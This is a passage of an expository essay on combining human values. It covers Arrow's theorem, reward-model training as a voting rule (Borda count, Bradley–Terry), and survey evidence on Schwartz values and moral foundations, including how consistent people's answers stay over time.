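Majority voting fails only one condition of Arrow's theorem, that the rule must always produce a ranking. A rule that copies Ann's ranking meets every condition except the one against letting a single person decide the result, and the ranking it produces is exactly as complex as Ann's. The theorem does not apply to Harsanyi's sum because the sum uses how strongly people prefer things as well as the order in which they rank them.

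Cycles disappear if people's preferences have enough in common. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities always produce a ranking when the options lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option.

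The three townspeople's preferences don't fit such a line. With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle option last, but each of the three priorities is last for someone, so none of them can be in the middle. Morreau (2025) makes this point about Condorcet's example in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

Single-peaked preferences are also shorter to describe. Once the line is known, 20 options have only 2^19 possible rankings, so a person's ranking takes 19 bits instead of 61. The majority's ranking is single-peaked on the same line, so it also takes 19 bits at most. Combining people's rankings adds no complexity here because they are all based on the same line. A shared line may be realistic for a tax rate, but the survey by Lauderdale and colleagues suggests that no single line fits most people's views across many issues.

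How often cycles arise is disputed. The *Social Choice Theory* entry reports that if every combination of rankings is equally likely, cycles become more common as voters and options increase, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. With three options and equally likely rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as the number of voters grows. The entry also cites experiments in which discussion seemed to move people towards single-peaked preferences.

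### Reward models as voting rules

AI developers already combine people's judgments when they train a reward model. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the model learns a score for each response that predicts their choices. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

probability of choosing A over B = e^score(A) / (e^score(A) + e^score(B)).

If all annotators share the same preferences apart from random slips, this procedure estimates those preferences. If they really disagree, it combines their preferences, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) emphasises.

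In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average share of wins in comparisons with all the other responses. Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts the actual number of wins for each response, so a response with more wins gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any response any score.

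A Borda count of the three townspeople's rankings gives a tie. Each priority beats one rival in two of the three rankings and the other rival in one, so all three priorities get the same score. This combined ranking is as short as a ranking can be, but it keeps none of Ann, Ben and Carla's preferences.

A Borda count can also reject an option that a majority prefers to every other option, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Suppose three annotators rank responses in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70%, so it comes first. If C were not in the data, A would come first. The combined ranking of A and B thus depends on which other responses the developers included.

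If the three annotators who prefer A pretend to rank B last, B's share falls to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may therefore have reason to misreport their preferences.

They also found that the scores rank responses in the same order as average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This resembles the favourable case of averaging, in which people's differences are interchangeable and cancel out.

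Their example of a failure is a college-admissions chatbot that can tell students about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to the 20% of users who are poor and −1 unit to the rest, who find it annoying. The average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out, so the reward model learns to score it low. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method which deterministically learns scores from such comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data. A student who would gain 10 units makes the same choice as one who would gain a tenth of a unit. Developers would need some other evidence of how much people care to find Harsanyi's sum.

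Researchers have since shown that other training methods amount to other voting rules. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs training objectives that approximate different rules, so developers can choose one deliberately. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses Nash learning, which replaces scores with a random mixture of responses that no other response would beat on average. With the five annotators it always chooses A, and with the three townspeople it picks each priority a third of the time. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes an explicit vote by a jury of reward models, each fitted to one annotator. In a demonstration with simulated annotators from three centuries, the choice of voting rule could substantially change which response won. A group's combined values therefore depend on the voting rule as well as on each member's values.

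Real reward models cannot give every response an arbitrary score, so they can violate even unanimous preferences. They represent each response as a point in a space of features and calculate its score from its position. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, construct cases in which two responses lie very close together and every voter prefers the same one, but voters disagree about all the other comparisons. The scoring function that best fits those disagreements gives the unanimously preferred response the lower score. The voters may be people or written principles such as helpfulness.

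Forcing many people's preferences into a formula of limited complexity can override something they all agree on. Earlier work had found this failure for linear scores, and Hollender and Kraiczy showed that it can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width of two or more. For linear scores, they could rule it out under idealised conditions in which the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and are equally far apart.

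*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One part comes from treating different responses as identical, and it shrinks as the representation of the responses becomes more detailed. The other comes from cycles in the annotators' pooled preferences, which no set of scores can fit, and it tends to grow as the model distinguishes more responses.

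Dong and colleagues measured both parts of the error on synthetic data and on people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and judgments of chatbot dialogues. As the representation became more detailed, the first part fell and the second rose, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A single score may therefore fit a group best when it leaves out some of the distinctions its members make.

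## Value questionnaires and the Schwartz circle

In the worked count, each person had a set of weights on one shared list of values. Psychologists who study values do much the same with real people by asking them all to rate the same questionnaire items. They can then test whether one structure fits most people and measure how much individual weights differ.

### Ten values in a circle

Most of this research uses a theory that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, call it the most widely cited model of values. Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations and guide people's lives. He reasoned that people everywhere have biological needs, have to coordinate with each other and depend on groups that must survive, and he derived ten basic values from these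 requirements. Nine of them belong to one end of an axis:

| End of an axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | power (wealth and control over others), achievement (success by social standards) |
| Openness to change | stimulation (novelty and excitement), self-direction (independent thought and action) |
| Self-transcendence | universalism (justice and the welfare of everyone), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) |
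| Conservation | tradition, conformity, security |

The tenth, hedonism, lies between achievement and stimulation. The values form a circle when read from top to bottom, with security next to power. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, as when a promotion brings both success and control over others. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, someone who works long hours to earn a promotion has less time to help a sick friend. Self-enhancement is therefore opposite self-transcendence, and openness to change is opposite conservation.

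In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values, the number used in the worked count. For example, they split self-direction into independence of thought and independence of action.

If the theory is right, ten ratings contain much less information than ten unrelated numbers would. For example, a person who cares unusually strongly about power probably also values achievement and cares less about universalism.

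### How the questionnaires work

The older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 57 items such as "pleasure" or "social order", each with a short explanation. Respondents rate how important each item is as a guiding principle in their lives, from 0 for unimportant to 7 for extremely important, with −1 for anything they oppose. The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents say on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. It has 40 items. The short version for the European Social Survey has 21, with three for universalism and two for every other value. A person's score on a value is the average of the ratings for its items.

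Researchers usually *centre* these scores by subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose Ann and Ben both rate tradition at 4, but Ann's ratings average 5 and Ben's average 3. Ann's centred score is −1 and Ben's is +1, so tradition is a lower priority for Ann than for Ben, relative to their other values. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents survey scales, recommends centring because people use rating scales differently. Schwartz's reason is that trade-offs between values influence behaviour.

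Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that a person's average rating may contain information. In a sample of 54,673 adults from 29 European countries, people with higher average ratings were somewhat more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). These people may care more about values in general, rather than just tending to give high ratings.

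Centring loses little when describing how one person trades values off, because adding a point to all of Ann's ratings doesn't change which value she would give up for another. But somebody combining Ann's values with Ben's might want to know whether she cares more than he does about everything on the list, and centring removes that information.

Centring also affects the evidence that values conflict. In Borg and Bardi's six samples, between 76% and 100% of the correlations between uncentred values were positive, so people who rated one value highly tended to rate most others highly too. Centring subtracts each person's average rating, which lowers the correlations. Ten unrelated ratings with equal variances would correlate with each other at about −0.11 after centring, so some of the negative correlation in centred data comes from the subtraction rather than from conflict between values.

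### Does the circle describe one person?

Most early evidence for the circle came from correlations across people. People who rate achievement higher than average tend to rate benevolence lower than average, but this pattern may hold in a large sample even if it is wrong about many of its members. Coelho and colleagues give the example of general practitioners, who presumably need to value both achievement and benevolence to do their job well.

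*Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (Borg, Bardi and Schwartz, 2017) tested individuals with an *unfolding model*, which turns ratings into distances. If the top of the scale is 6, a rating of 6 becomes a distance of 0 and a rating of 2 a distance of 4. A program then places every person and every value as a point on a plane and moves the points until each person's distances to the values match the ratings as closely as possible. Someone who rates achievement at 6 and benevolence at 2 ends up near the achievement point and far from the benevolence point. The procedure doesn't require the values to form a circle or appear in any particular order.

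They used five samples: 327 psychology students and 69 other students in Britain, 2,261 people representative of the British population, 151 American adults and 75 Iranian students. Clear circles appeared in all five, with the values largely in the predicted order. The model also represented most individuals well. This result explains the older evidence too. Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches*, showed that if the unfolding model holds for individuals, the usual pattern of correlations across people follows, but that pattern does not imply that the model holds for individuals.

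The method may produce circles too easily. The analysis got distances by subtracting ratings from a chosen number, and for the centred ratings it used, that choice is partly arbitrary. Borg and Bardi point out that a very large number makes all the distances almost equal, and a ring of values around a tight cluster of people will then fit any data perfectly. They repeated the analysis of the same five samples with uncentred ratings, for which the top of the scale is the natural number to subtract from. The circle appeared again, but only when the program could use three dimensions. The ten value points lay almost on a plane, and a person's distance from that plane mostly reflected their average rating.

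A person's ten ratings reduce fairly well to three numbers, two for a position among the values and one for the average rating. In the sample of 69 students, the remaining mismatch was only about 2% of the sum of squared distances. This percentage makes the fit look somewhat better than it is, because the total includes the average distance as well as the differences between ratings. At four bits per number, a position takes 8 bits, while ten separate weights take 40. The conflict between achievement and benevolence appears within one person's ratings as well as between people, so considering only one person does not avoid it.

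The circle may partly reflect what the words mean. Coelho and colleagues asked 109 students how similar 16 values were, in all 120 pairs, without asking how important they were. In this and six further studies, with a total of 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil, the judgments produced arrangements broadly like Schwartz's. Someone who thinks "wealth" and "ambition" mean similar things may give them similar importance ratings for that reason alone. But an earlier study they cite found a correlation of −0.26 between how similar two values seemed in meaning and how differently people rated their importance. Similarity of meaning therefore accounted for only about 7% of the variation in those differences.

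A description of humanity's values needs to include the circle only once, whatever produces it. The circle is mainly part of what people share, so what remains to be described for each person includes their position on it.

### A common ranking of values

People in different countries also tend to put the ten values in a similar order. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared average ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 and college students in 54. Benevolence came first in all three groups, followed closely by self-direction and universalism. Power came last, below stimulation and tradition. On average, a representative sample's ratings correlated at 0.92 with the average of the other samples. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports the same general ranking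 among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries.

The main exception was sub-Saharan Africa, where Black teachers and students rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. African student samples correlated at only 0.73 with the common ranking but at 0.94 with each other, so they seem to share a different ranking. The choice of items also has some effect. When Schwartz and Bardi randomly split each value's items in half, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.82.

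They explain the ranking by what groups need to function. Families and other close groups depend on loyalty and help, so parents teach benevolence early and often, while pursuing power can damage cooperation. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a theory, and the ratings don't prove it.

Individuals agree less closely than national averages, which correlate at 0.92, because averaging removes most personal differences. Borg and Bardi's summary statistics for the 54,673 Europeans allow a rough estimate of agreement between individuals. On the six-point scale, the population's averages for the ten values have a variance of about 0.24 around their overall mean, which is the common ranking's contribution to a person's profile. People's centred ratings have a variance of about 0.71 around those averages. The common ranking therefore accounts for 0.24/(0.24 + 0.71), or about a quarter,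 of the variation in a typical profile, and the profiles of two randomly chosen Europeans would correlate at about 0.25.

People's lasting priorities probably agree more than this, because measuring each value with only two or three items adds a lot of noise. Still, the gap between 0.25 and 0.92 is large. The common ranking describes almost any national average well but most people poorly.

### How much of the disagreement lies between countries

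Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked at individuals as well as averages. They used three datasets that measure values in different ways: the Schwartz Value Survey from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, the Portrait Values Questionnaire from 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey from 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong. Respondents widely agreed in rating values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence highly. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value whose importance people agree on within a culture but not between cultures.

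The European data in Borg and Bardi's article fit this pattern. Ratings of universalism and benevolence, two of the most highly rated values, vary least between people, with standard deviations of about 0.8, compared with 1.2 for stimulation. But ratings near the top of a scale have less room to vary, so part of this consensus may come from the scale.

The intraclass correlation gives the share of all variation that lies between countries if countries replace persons in the formula. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated it for 243 World Values Survey questions put to 87,882 people in 59 countries. The average was 9% for questions about science and technology, 13% for economic ones, 26% for religion and 31% for sexuality. They also cite about 25% for devoutness in Fischer and Schwartz's data. In every domain, most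 of the variation was between people in the same country, though this includes noise because each person answered only once.

Knowing someone's country therefore shortens a description of their values very little. If 10% of the variance in a value lies between countries, the description of a person's rating gets shorter by ½ log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.08 bits, by the formula for bits per dimension. Even if the share is 31%, the reduction is only 0.27 bits.

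Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, present the same kind of evidence in terms of similarity. They measure how much of the area under the distributions of two groups' answers overlaps. If the distributions are bell curves whose averages differ by half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium difference, the overlap is 80%. They compared 86,272 people from 60 countries on the ten Schwartz values and 12 other measures, such as trust and moral attitudes.

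| People grouped by | Average overlap | Smallest overlap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 84% | 6%, on sexual and personal morality |
| Religious denomination | 91% | 66%, on domestic violence |
| Income | 96% | 79%, on left–right politics |
| Education | 96% | 74%, on sexual and personal morality |
| Age | 96% | 65%, on stimulation |
| Gender | 97% | 90%, on stimulation |

The 6% comes from questions on subjects such as abortion and homosexuality, with Pakistan at one extreme and the Netherlands and Sweden at the other. Hanel and colleagues count two groups as more different than similar if their answers overlap by less than half and their medians are more than half the scale apart. Only 274 of 41,821 comparisons met both conditions, all of them between countries.

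These overlaps compare whole groups, so two groups with identical distributions overlap completely even if each contains people at every point on the scale. In a bell-shaped distribution, two randomly chosen members of the same group differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the means of two countries in this study differed by an average of only 0.39. Groups overlap so much partly because the people within them differ so much, so restricting a population to one country removes little of its disagreement.

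### Where the circle fits badly

Evidence for the circle is weaker when researchers use stricter tests on more varied samples. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) collected 318 tables of correlations between the ten values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. They note that the scaling methods behind most earlier findings are biased towards showing circles and rely heavily on the researcher's visual judgment. They instead fitted a mathematical model in which the correlation between two values falls as the angle between them on the circle grows.

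The tables differed too much to combine, so they were first sorted into eight clusters with similar correlations. The circle fitted well in three clusters, with about half the participants, and clearly failed in two, with more than a third. The other three gave mixed results. In one of them, all ten values correlated positively and fell within half of the circle, perhaps because respondents tended to rate everything high or everything low.

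Steinmetz and colleagues attribute the differences between clusters to combinations of culture, questionnaire, survey method and age. Culture alone didn't explain the failures. One of the two failing clusters was mostly Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey, but other Eastern European samples were in a cluster that came closer to the circle.

In both failing clusters, the values formed two groups, with openness and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that this may be a contrast between modern and traditional outlooks. If so, one number, rather than the circle's two, would describe much of how people in these samples differ. A bad fit therefore doesn't show that people's values are more complex than the theory implies.

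The variety of clusters lengthens the description of humanity. A distribution over ten values needs ten averages, ten variances and 45 correlations, which is 65 numbers, so eight clusters would need 520. At 10 bits per number, that is 5,200 bits, compared with 650 for a single cluster. As in the worked count, this difference matters only if the shared part of the description is small.

### The same word and different acts

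The high consensus on values like benevolence might also hide disagreement about what they require. Two people may both give helpfulness the top rating even if one thinks of lending a cousin money and the other of volunteering at a hospital. Psychologists call such concrete examples *instantiations* of a value.

In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues studied how students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom connect values to behaviour. In the first study, 630 participants gave examples of behaviour that expresses particular values. The typical examples differed between countries in several meaningful ways, but they also varied a great deal within each country. In the second study, 677 participants successfully matched examples to the values they came from, even when only people in another country had thought of those examples.

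This result makes the individual remainder look smaller than the variety of examples suggests. A Brazilian and a Briton may think of different acts first but recognise each other's examples, so much of the knowledge of what counts as helpful seems to be shared. But someone can recognise that volunteering at a hospital is helpful and still care only about relatives. A complete description of that person's values would have to include this preference, which ratings of helpfulness don't measure.

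### What a fixed list leaves out

A questionnaire's format limits how much complexity it can detect. The short Portrait Values Questionnaire has 21 items with six possible answers each, so a completed form contains at most 21 × log₂ 6, or about 54 bits. That is enough to give everyone alive a different set of answers, but the limit is the same however complicated a person's values are. The finding that a few numbers summarise most people's answers is therefore evidence about their broad priorities, but it can't show that the rest of their values are simple.

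Schwartz and Bardi describe a test of whether the list is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added as many as six values they thought were important in their culture and missing from the survey. The added values correlated with the existing values they seemed to belong with, and the analysis showed no missing type of motivation. This is good evidence that the ten headings cover most of the general goals people recognise. But a new value can correlate with an old one and still include something the old one lacks. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019, *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's...*) compared the Portrait Values Questionnaire with another list and found that "peace of mind" might be an additional basic value, and that religion fitted into the circle but also had a component the ten values didn't capture.

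A more basic limit is that everyone rates the same general words, so the data leave out attachments to particular things, like the oak in the earlier example. These attachments might add a great deal to each person's description or very little, and every result from these questionnaires is consistent with either. The ratings also give one weight per value for life as a whole, so they can't show whether a person's weights change with the situation.

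## Moral foundations surveys

The Schwartz questionnaires cover what guides people's lives in general, while a second family of surveys covers only what people think is right and wrong. These surveys grew out of *moral foundations theory*, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004. Haidt and Joseph proposed that moralities everywhere build on five concerns: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity of body and spirit.

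*Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* lists four claims behind the theory. The first is that people are born with a "first draft" of morality, and the second is that their culture edits it as they grow up. The third is that moral judgments start as gut feelings and the reasons come later. The fourth is that there are several foundations because human ancestors faced several recurring problems of living together.

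If people differ only in how much weight they give to the same five foundations, describing one person takes only 20 bits beyond the shared foundations, at four bits per weight as in the worked count. But if the foundations themselves differ between societies, describing humanity takes several sets of foundations, while describing one person takes only one.

Cultural editing could also add a great deal to the description. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes research from the 1980s on Brahmins in India, who believed that death pollutes and thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) A high weight on purity doesn't specify a rule about haircuts, so a program would need the local rule as well. If 1,000 communities each had 10,000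 bits of such rules, one person's description would need 10,000 of those bits, but humanity's would need all ten million, which is ten times the shared part assumed in the worked count.

Those figures are invented, and not every local rule belongs in a value system. If a son would drop the rule about hair once he stopped believing that death pollutes, he values purity or his father's memory for its own sake and keeps the rule because of his beliefs. The surveys don't measure which rules people would keep if their beliefs changed.

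### Liberals and conservatives

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items, six for each foundation. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their judgments of right and wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. For the other half, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. Each answer is scored from 0 to 5, and a foundation's score is the average of its six answers.

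The theory became famous for its account of how liberals and conservatives differ. *When Morality Opposes Justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) proposed that liberals build their morality on care and fairness, and conservatives on all five foundations. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reported four studies that tested this. Liberals consistently endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed the five more equally.

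Haidt (2016), in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, reports how moral foundation scores vary with politics in a database of 28,596 people, mostly Americans. The more conservative people said they were, the lower they scored on care (a correlation of −0.29) and fairness (−0.43), and the higher they scored on loyalty (0.43), authority (0.55) and purity (0.54). These correlations are strong for survey research, but politics accounts for at most 30% of the variation in any score. By the formula for bits per dimension, knowing someone's politics shortens the description of their authority score by about 0.25 bits and of their care score by 0.06 bits.

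Haidt and Graham also wrote that justice makes up half of the moral world for liberals but only a fifth for conservatives. Haidt later rejected such fractions and said that care and fairness support most of morality for nearly everyone in the West, whatever their politics. On this later view, liberals and conservatives seem to share much of their morality and differ in emphasis.

It is also unclear whether moral foundations shape politics or politics shapes them. In *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith analysed two panel studies and one nationally representative survey, and found that people's ideology predicted their moral intuitions. This undermines the metaphor of foundations, but it hardly affects description length, because a correlation between two scores saves the same number of bits whichever one shapes the other.

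### Splitting fairness in two

Critics complained that "fairness" mixed two ideas, since some people think everyone should get the same and others think people should get what they earn. Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with *equality* and *proportionality* and wrote a new questionnaire. They tested 116 candidate items on 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and kept 50. They then tested those 50 on 3,902 people in 19 other nations, about 205 in each, and kept 36. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them.

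Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality seems justified, because the two correlated at only 0.21 on average across the 19 nations, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Somebody who wants incomes to be equal may or may not want hard workers to earn more, so the old fairness score missed a real difference between people. Describing that difference takes one more weight, or another four bits, per person.

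Atari and colleagues published each nation's averages and standard deviations, which are enough to estimate how much of the variation lies between nations:

| Foundation | Lowest national average | Highest national average | Variation between nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.03 (Japan) | 4.38 (Egypt) | 14% |
| Equality | 2.27 (Japan) | 3.56 (Egypt) | 10% |
| Proportionality | 3.14 (Japan) | 4.37 (Egypt) | 15% |
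| Loyalty | 2.66 (Japan) | 4.42 (Egypt) | 19% |
| Authority | 2.67 (Japan) | 4.21 (Nigeria) | 17% |
| Purity | 2.51 (Ireland) | 4.19 (Egypt) | 31% |

As with the World Values Survey, most of the variation is between people in the same country, and countries differ most on subjects related to religion and sex. Muslims in these samples averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45.

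Japanese respondents scored lowest on five foundations, and Egyptians scored highest on five. The scores are not centred, so some of the gap probably comes from how people in each country use a five-point scale. The percentages in the table may therefore overstate how much nations differ in their priorities.

### Whether the foundations are the same everywhere

Comparing scores between countries makes sense only if the questionnaire works the same way in each, which psychologists call *measurement invariance*. The same items have to group together, and each item has to reflect its foundation about equally strongly. Two people who care equally about purity should also give similar ratings to the purity items, whether they live in Chile or Russia.

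Atari and colleagues cite a test of the original questionnaire's 20-item version, which found that scores from 27 countries weren't comparable. In each of the first nine countries examined, fitting the five-foundation model gave an estimated correlation above 1 between at least two foundations. A real correlation can't exceed 1, and such an estimate usually means that the model assumes more separate factors than the data contain. However, the respondents were students, the samples were fairly small and everyone saw the items in the same order, any of which could have made the foundations look less distinct.

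Doğruyol and colleagues got a more favourable result in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* (2019). They found support for at least five moralities in data from 30 societies, though how strongly items were linked to foundations differed between WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. Atari and colleagues object to sorting societies into these two groups, because societies differ by degrees. Pooling many countries can also average out what is distinctive about each, which may be why the model passed this test but failed the country-by-country one.

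The new questionnaire does better. A model with the same six foundations fitted all 19 nations reasonably well, although one of the three usual measures of fit was 0.896, below the common standard of 0.95. Atari and colleagues considered the averages for five foundations comparable across nations because few enough items behaved differently. Loyalty narrowly met the 25% limit, with 24.6% of its item baselines differing, but purity exceeded it at 39.5%. The most troublesome purity item, that the human body should be treated like a temple, was more closely tied to authority than to purity in the pooled data.

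This is weaker evidence for universal foundations than it looks. Atari and colleagues discarded 14 of the 50 items because these didn't clearly belong to one foundation, then tested the six-foundation model on the same 3,902 people whose answers they had used to choose the items. Items chosen this way will tend to fit the model. The study shows that people in 19 nations can recognise six common themes, but a seventh theme that matters in only a few nations would have had little chance of appearing.

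The way the foundations cluster clearly varies between nations. In the United States, Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality form one cluster, while loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality form another, much as the theory's account of politics suggests. In Peru, equality clusters with purity. In the remaining 16 nations, all six foundations form a single cluster. Each nation's sample has only about 205 people, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. A tendency to give high or low ratings throughout would also push the foundations into one cluster.

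If all the patterns are real, one structure for everybody takes 270 bits and separate structures for 19 nations take 5,130, counted the same way as the clusters of Schwartz correlations. That is again small compared with a million-bit shared part. The local rules that cultures add to each foundation could add far more, but these statistics don't measure them.

### How steady the scores are

The weight a person gives to a moral foundation belongs in a description of their values only if it lasts. In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues (2016) tested whether these weights last by surveying Australian twins around 2008 and again around 2010. They found that individuals' moral foundations varied substantially over time, and they found little evidence that the scores were heritable. They argued that both results count against a theory that derives political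 attitudes from innate moral modules.

Haidt, who had reviewed an earlier draft, replied that the study had barely measured the foundations, because its first round used only two items for each. In his own database, cutting the scales from six items to those two lowered their average reliability from 0.74 to 0.53. He argued that such crude measurements couldn't show whether a person's foundations had changed.

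Smith and colleagues had defended the two-item scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with four-item versions, but those versions included the same two items. Haidt generated columns of random digits and found that the average of two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of those two plus two more.

His objection is strong. The second round used four items per foundation, with an average reliability of 0.71 in his data. Even if nobody's morality changed, two measurements with reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.71 would correlate at only about 0.61. The twin study therefore can't distinguish changes in people's morality from measurement error in the questionnaire.

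Longer versions give steadier scores, but not consistently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, report two sets of correlations between first and second answers:

| Foundation | 123 students, about five weeks apart | 137 adults, one month apart |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Loyalty | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.59 |
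| Purity | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, reanalysed a panel of 127 people who answered three times. Averaged within each foundation, the correlations for the agree-or-disagree items were about 0.7 over two and a half years and between 0.73 and 0.83 over the following year. These people's answers were therefore steadier over years than those of the 137 adults were over a month. People who stay in a survey for three and a half years may be unusually consistent, and the comparison suggests that the choice of sample matters more than the time between surveys.

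Correlations can stay steady even when many answers change. Over the two and a half years, 13% to 20% of answers, depending on the foundation, crossed the scale's midpoint. Rehren found that most of the new answers didn't last, though they should have if people had changed their minds for reasons. People who had reversed an answer between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again in the third, and smaller changes also tended to be reversed. Most of this movement therefore looks like each person's answers varying around a stable or indifferent position rather than moral development.

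If the tolerated error is the within-person variance, as suggested earlier, these correlations imply that the five weights take about 3.5 bits in total for the students and 1.4 for the adults, or less if the foundations are correlated. Most of the 20 bits allowed above, four for each weight, would record noise, at least when somebody answers the questionnaire only once.

### Seven problems of cooperation

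In a rival theory, Oliver Curry and colleagues hold that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurrent problems of cooperation in social life. As Rehren describes it, the theory distinguishes seven kinds of cooperation, each with its own moral domain. The domains are family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property, and do not include purity.

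The questionnaire for this theory has 42 items and seems to measure people more reliably. Curry and colleagues gave both questionnaires to the same 137 adults twice, a month apart. The correlations between the two sittings ranged from 0.66 for fairness to 0.87 for family on the 42-item questionnaire, and from 0.46 to 0.75 on the moral foundations one. By the same calculation as before, the seven weights take about 5.5 bits per person instead of 1.4. The same people answered both questionnaires, so the individual remainder that a survey detects depends heavily on the survey.

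A person's description is about as long with five moral foundations as with six or seven, and the foundations overlap with other measures. In another study by Atari and colleagues, authority scores correlated at 0.76 with ratings of tradition, obedience and similar items from the Schwartz Value Survey. Anyone who already has a person's Schwartz profile learns much less from the foundation scores than the number of foundations suggests.

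The two theories differ more in what they imply about the shared part. Moral foundations theory treats each foundation as a separate product of evolution, so a program would have to contain each one. If morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, a program might derive much of it from a general account of those problems. That would be a partial exception to Yudkowsky's claim that values are incompressible. Other psychologists have proposed even shorter lists, and according to Atari and colleagues, Lawrence Kohlberg reduced morality to justice, while Kurt Gray and his colleagues reduce it to harm.

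But a shorter list of headings doesn't necessarily make the program shorter. If all wrongs are harms, the account of harm has to explain why getting a haircut can wrong your dead father. A theory based on cooperation has the same problem. One item in Curry's questionnaire states that it's acceptable to steal food if you are starving. To predict who would agree, and whether they would say the same about stealing medicine or stealing from someone else who is starving, a program must specify when need outweighs property in particular cases, which neither theory's list of domains does.

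## Measuring the same person again and again

Psychologists use *experience sampling* to find out whether a value matters equally to a person in different situations, such as in a meeting and at a sick friend's bedside. A phone prompts people several times a day, often at random times, to report what they are doing and what matters to them at that moment. Each person answers the same questions dozens of times, so researchers can directly measure how much one person's answers vary.

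### Variable behaviour and steady averages

The best-known results concern personality. The psychologist William Fleeson reported three studies in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (2001) that each followed people's everyday behaviour for two to three weeks. In studies of this kind, participants rate from 1 to 7 how well each of five traits, such as extraversion, describes their current behaviour. The typical participant showed nearly every level of every trait at some point. In a later article, *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, Fleeson reports that one person's behaviour typically varied more from moment to moment than average behaviour varied between people. It also varied as much as the person's moods did.

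Yet each person's average hardly changed from week to week. Fleeson found that people's averages in one week typically correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another. By contrast, a 1968 review by Walter Mischel found that behaviour in one situation correlated with behaviour in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4, so the most talkative people at a party are often not the most talkative in a seminar.

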